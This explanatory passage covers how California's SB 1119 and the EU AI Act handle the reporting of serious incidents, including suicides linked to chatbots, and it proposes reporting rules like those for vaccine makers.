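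California may soon collect better information about children. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of laws that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The Assembly passed SB 1119, one of the bills before the legislature that summer, on 31 August (LegiScan, 2026, *CA SB1119*). The July version of the bill would have required independent audits (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026, *SB 1119*). It would also have had the attorney general set up a public system for reporting incidents by January 2028 and let qualified researchers study anonymised, aggregated audit data. Legislators later amended the bill, so these details may have changed. Aggregated data could not be used to link individual users to health or death records.

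Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers deaths, but probably few of those linked to AI emotional support, because it applies only to high-risk systems. That legal category includes AI for hiring, education and access to essential services, but emotional support is not listed. A therapy chatbot could qualify if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, while a general-purpose chatbot or companion app usually would not.

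An amendment published on 24 July 2026 also postponed the high-risk rules, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* says these products include medical devices. A company will have up to ten days to report a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents, according to AI CERTs' summary of the European Commission's draft guidance.

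The amendment also makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. ChatGPT and Gemini fit that description. Article 55 of the Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and this duty is more likely to cover a suicide linked to ChatGPT.

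Even then, a company has to decide whether its chatbot contributed to the death. Under Article 73, the reporting deadline runs from when the company establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a suicide, the company can nearly always dispute both. A rule like the one for American vaccine makers would require companies to report every suicide they learn of among recent users, along with the model version and the total number of users. Investigators would then assess whether the chatbot contributed.
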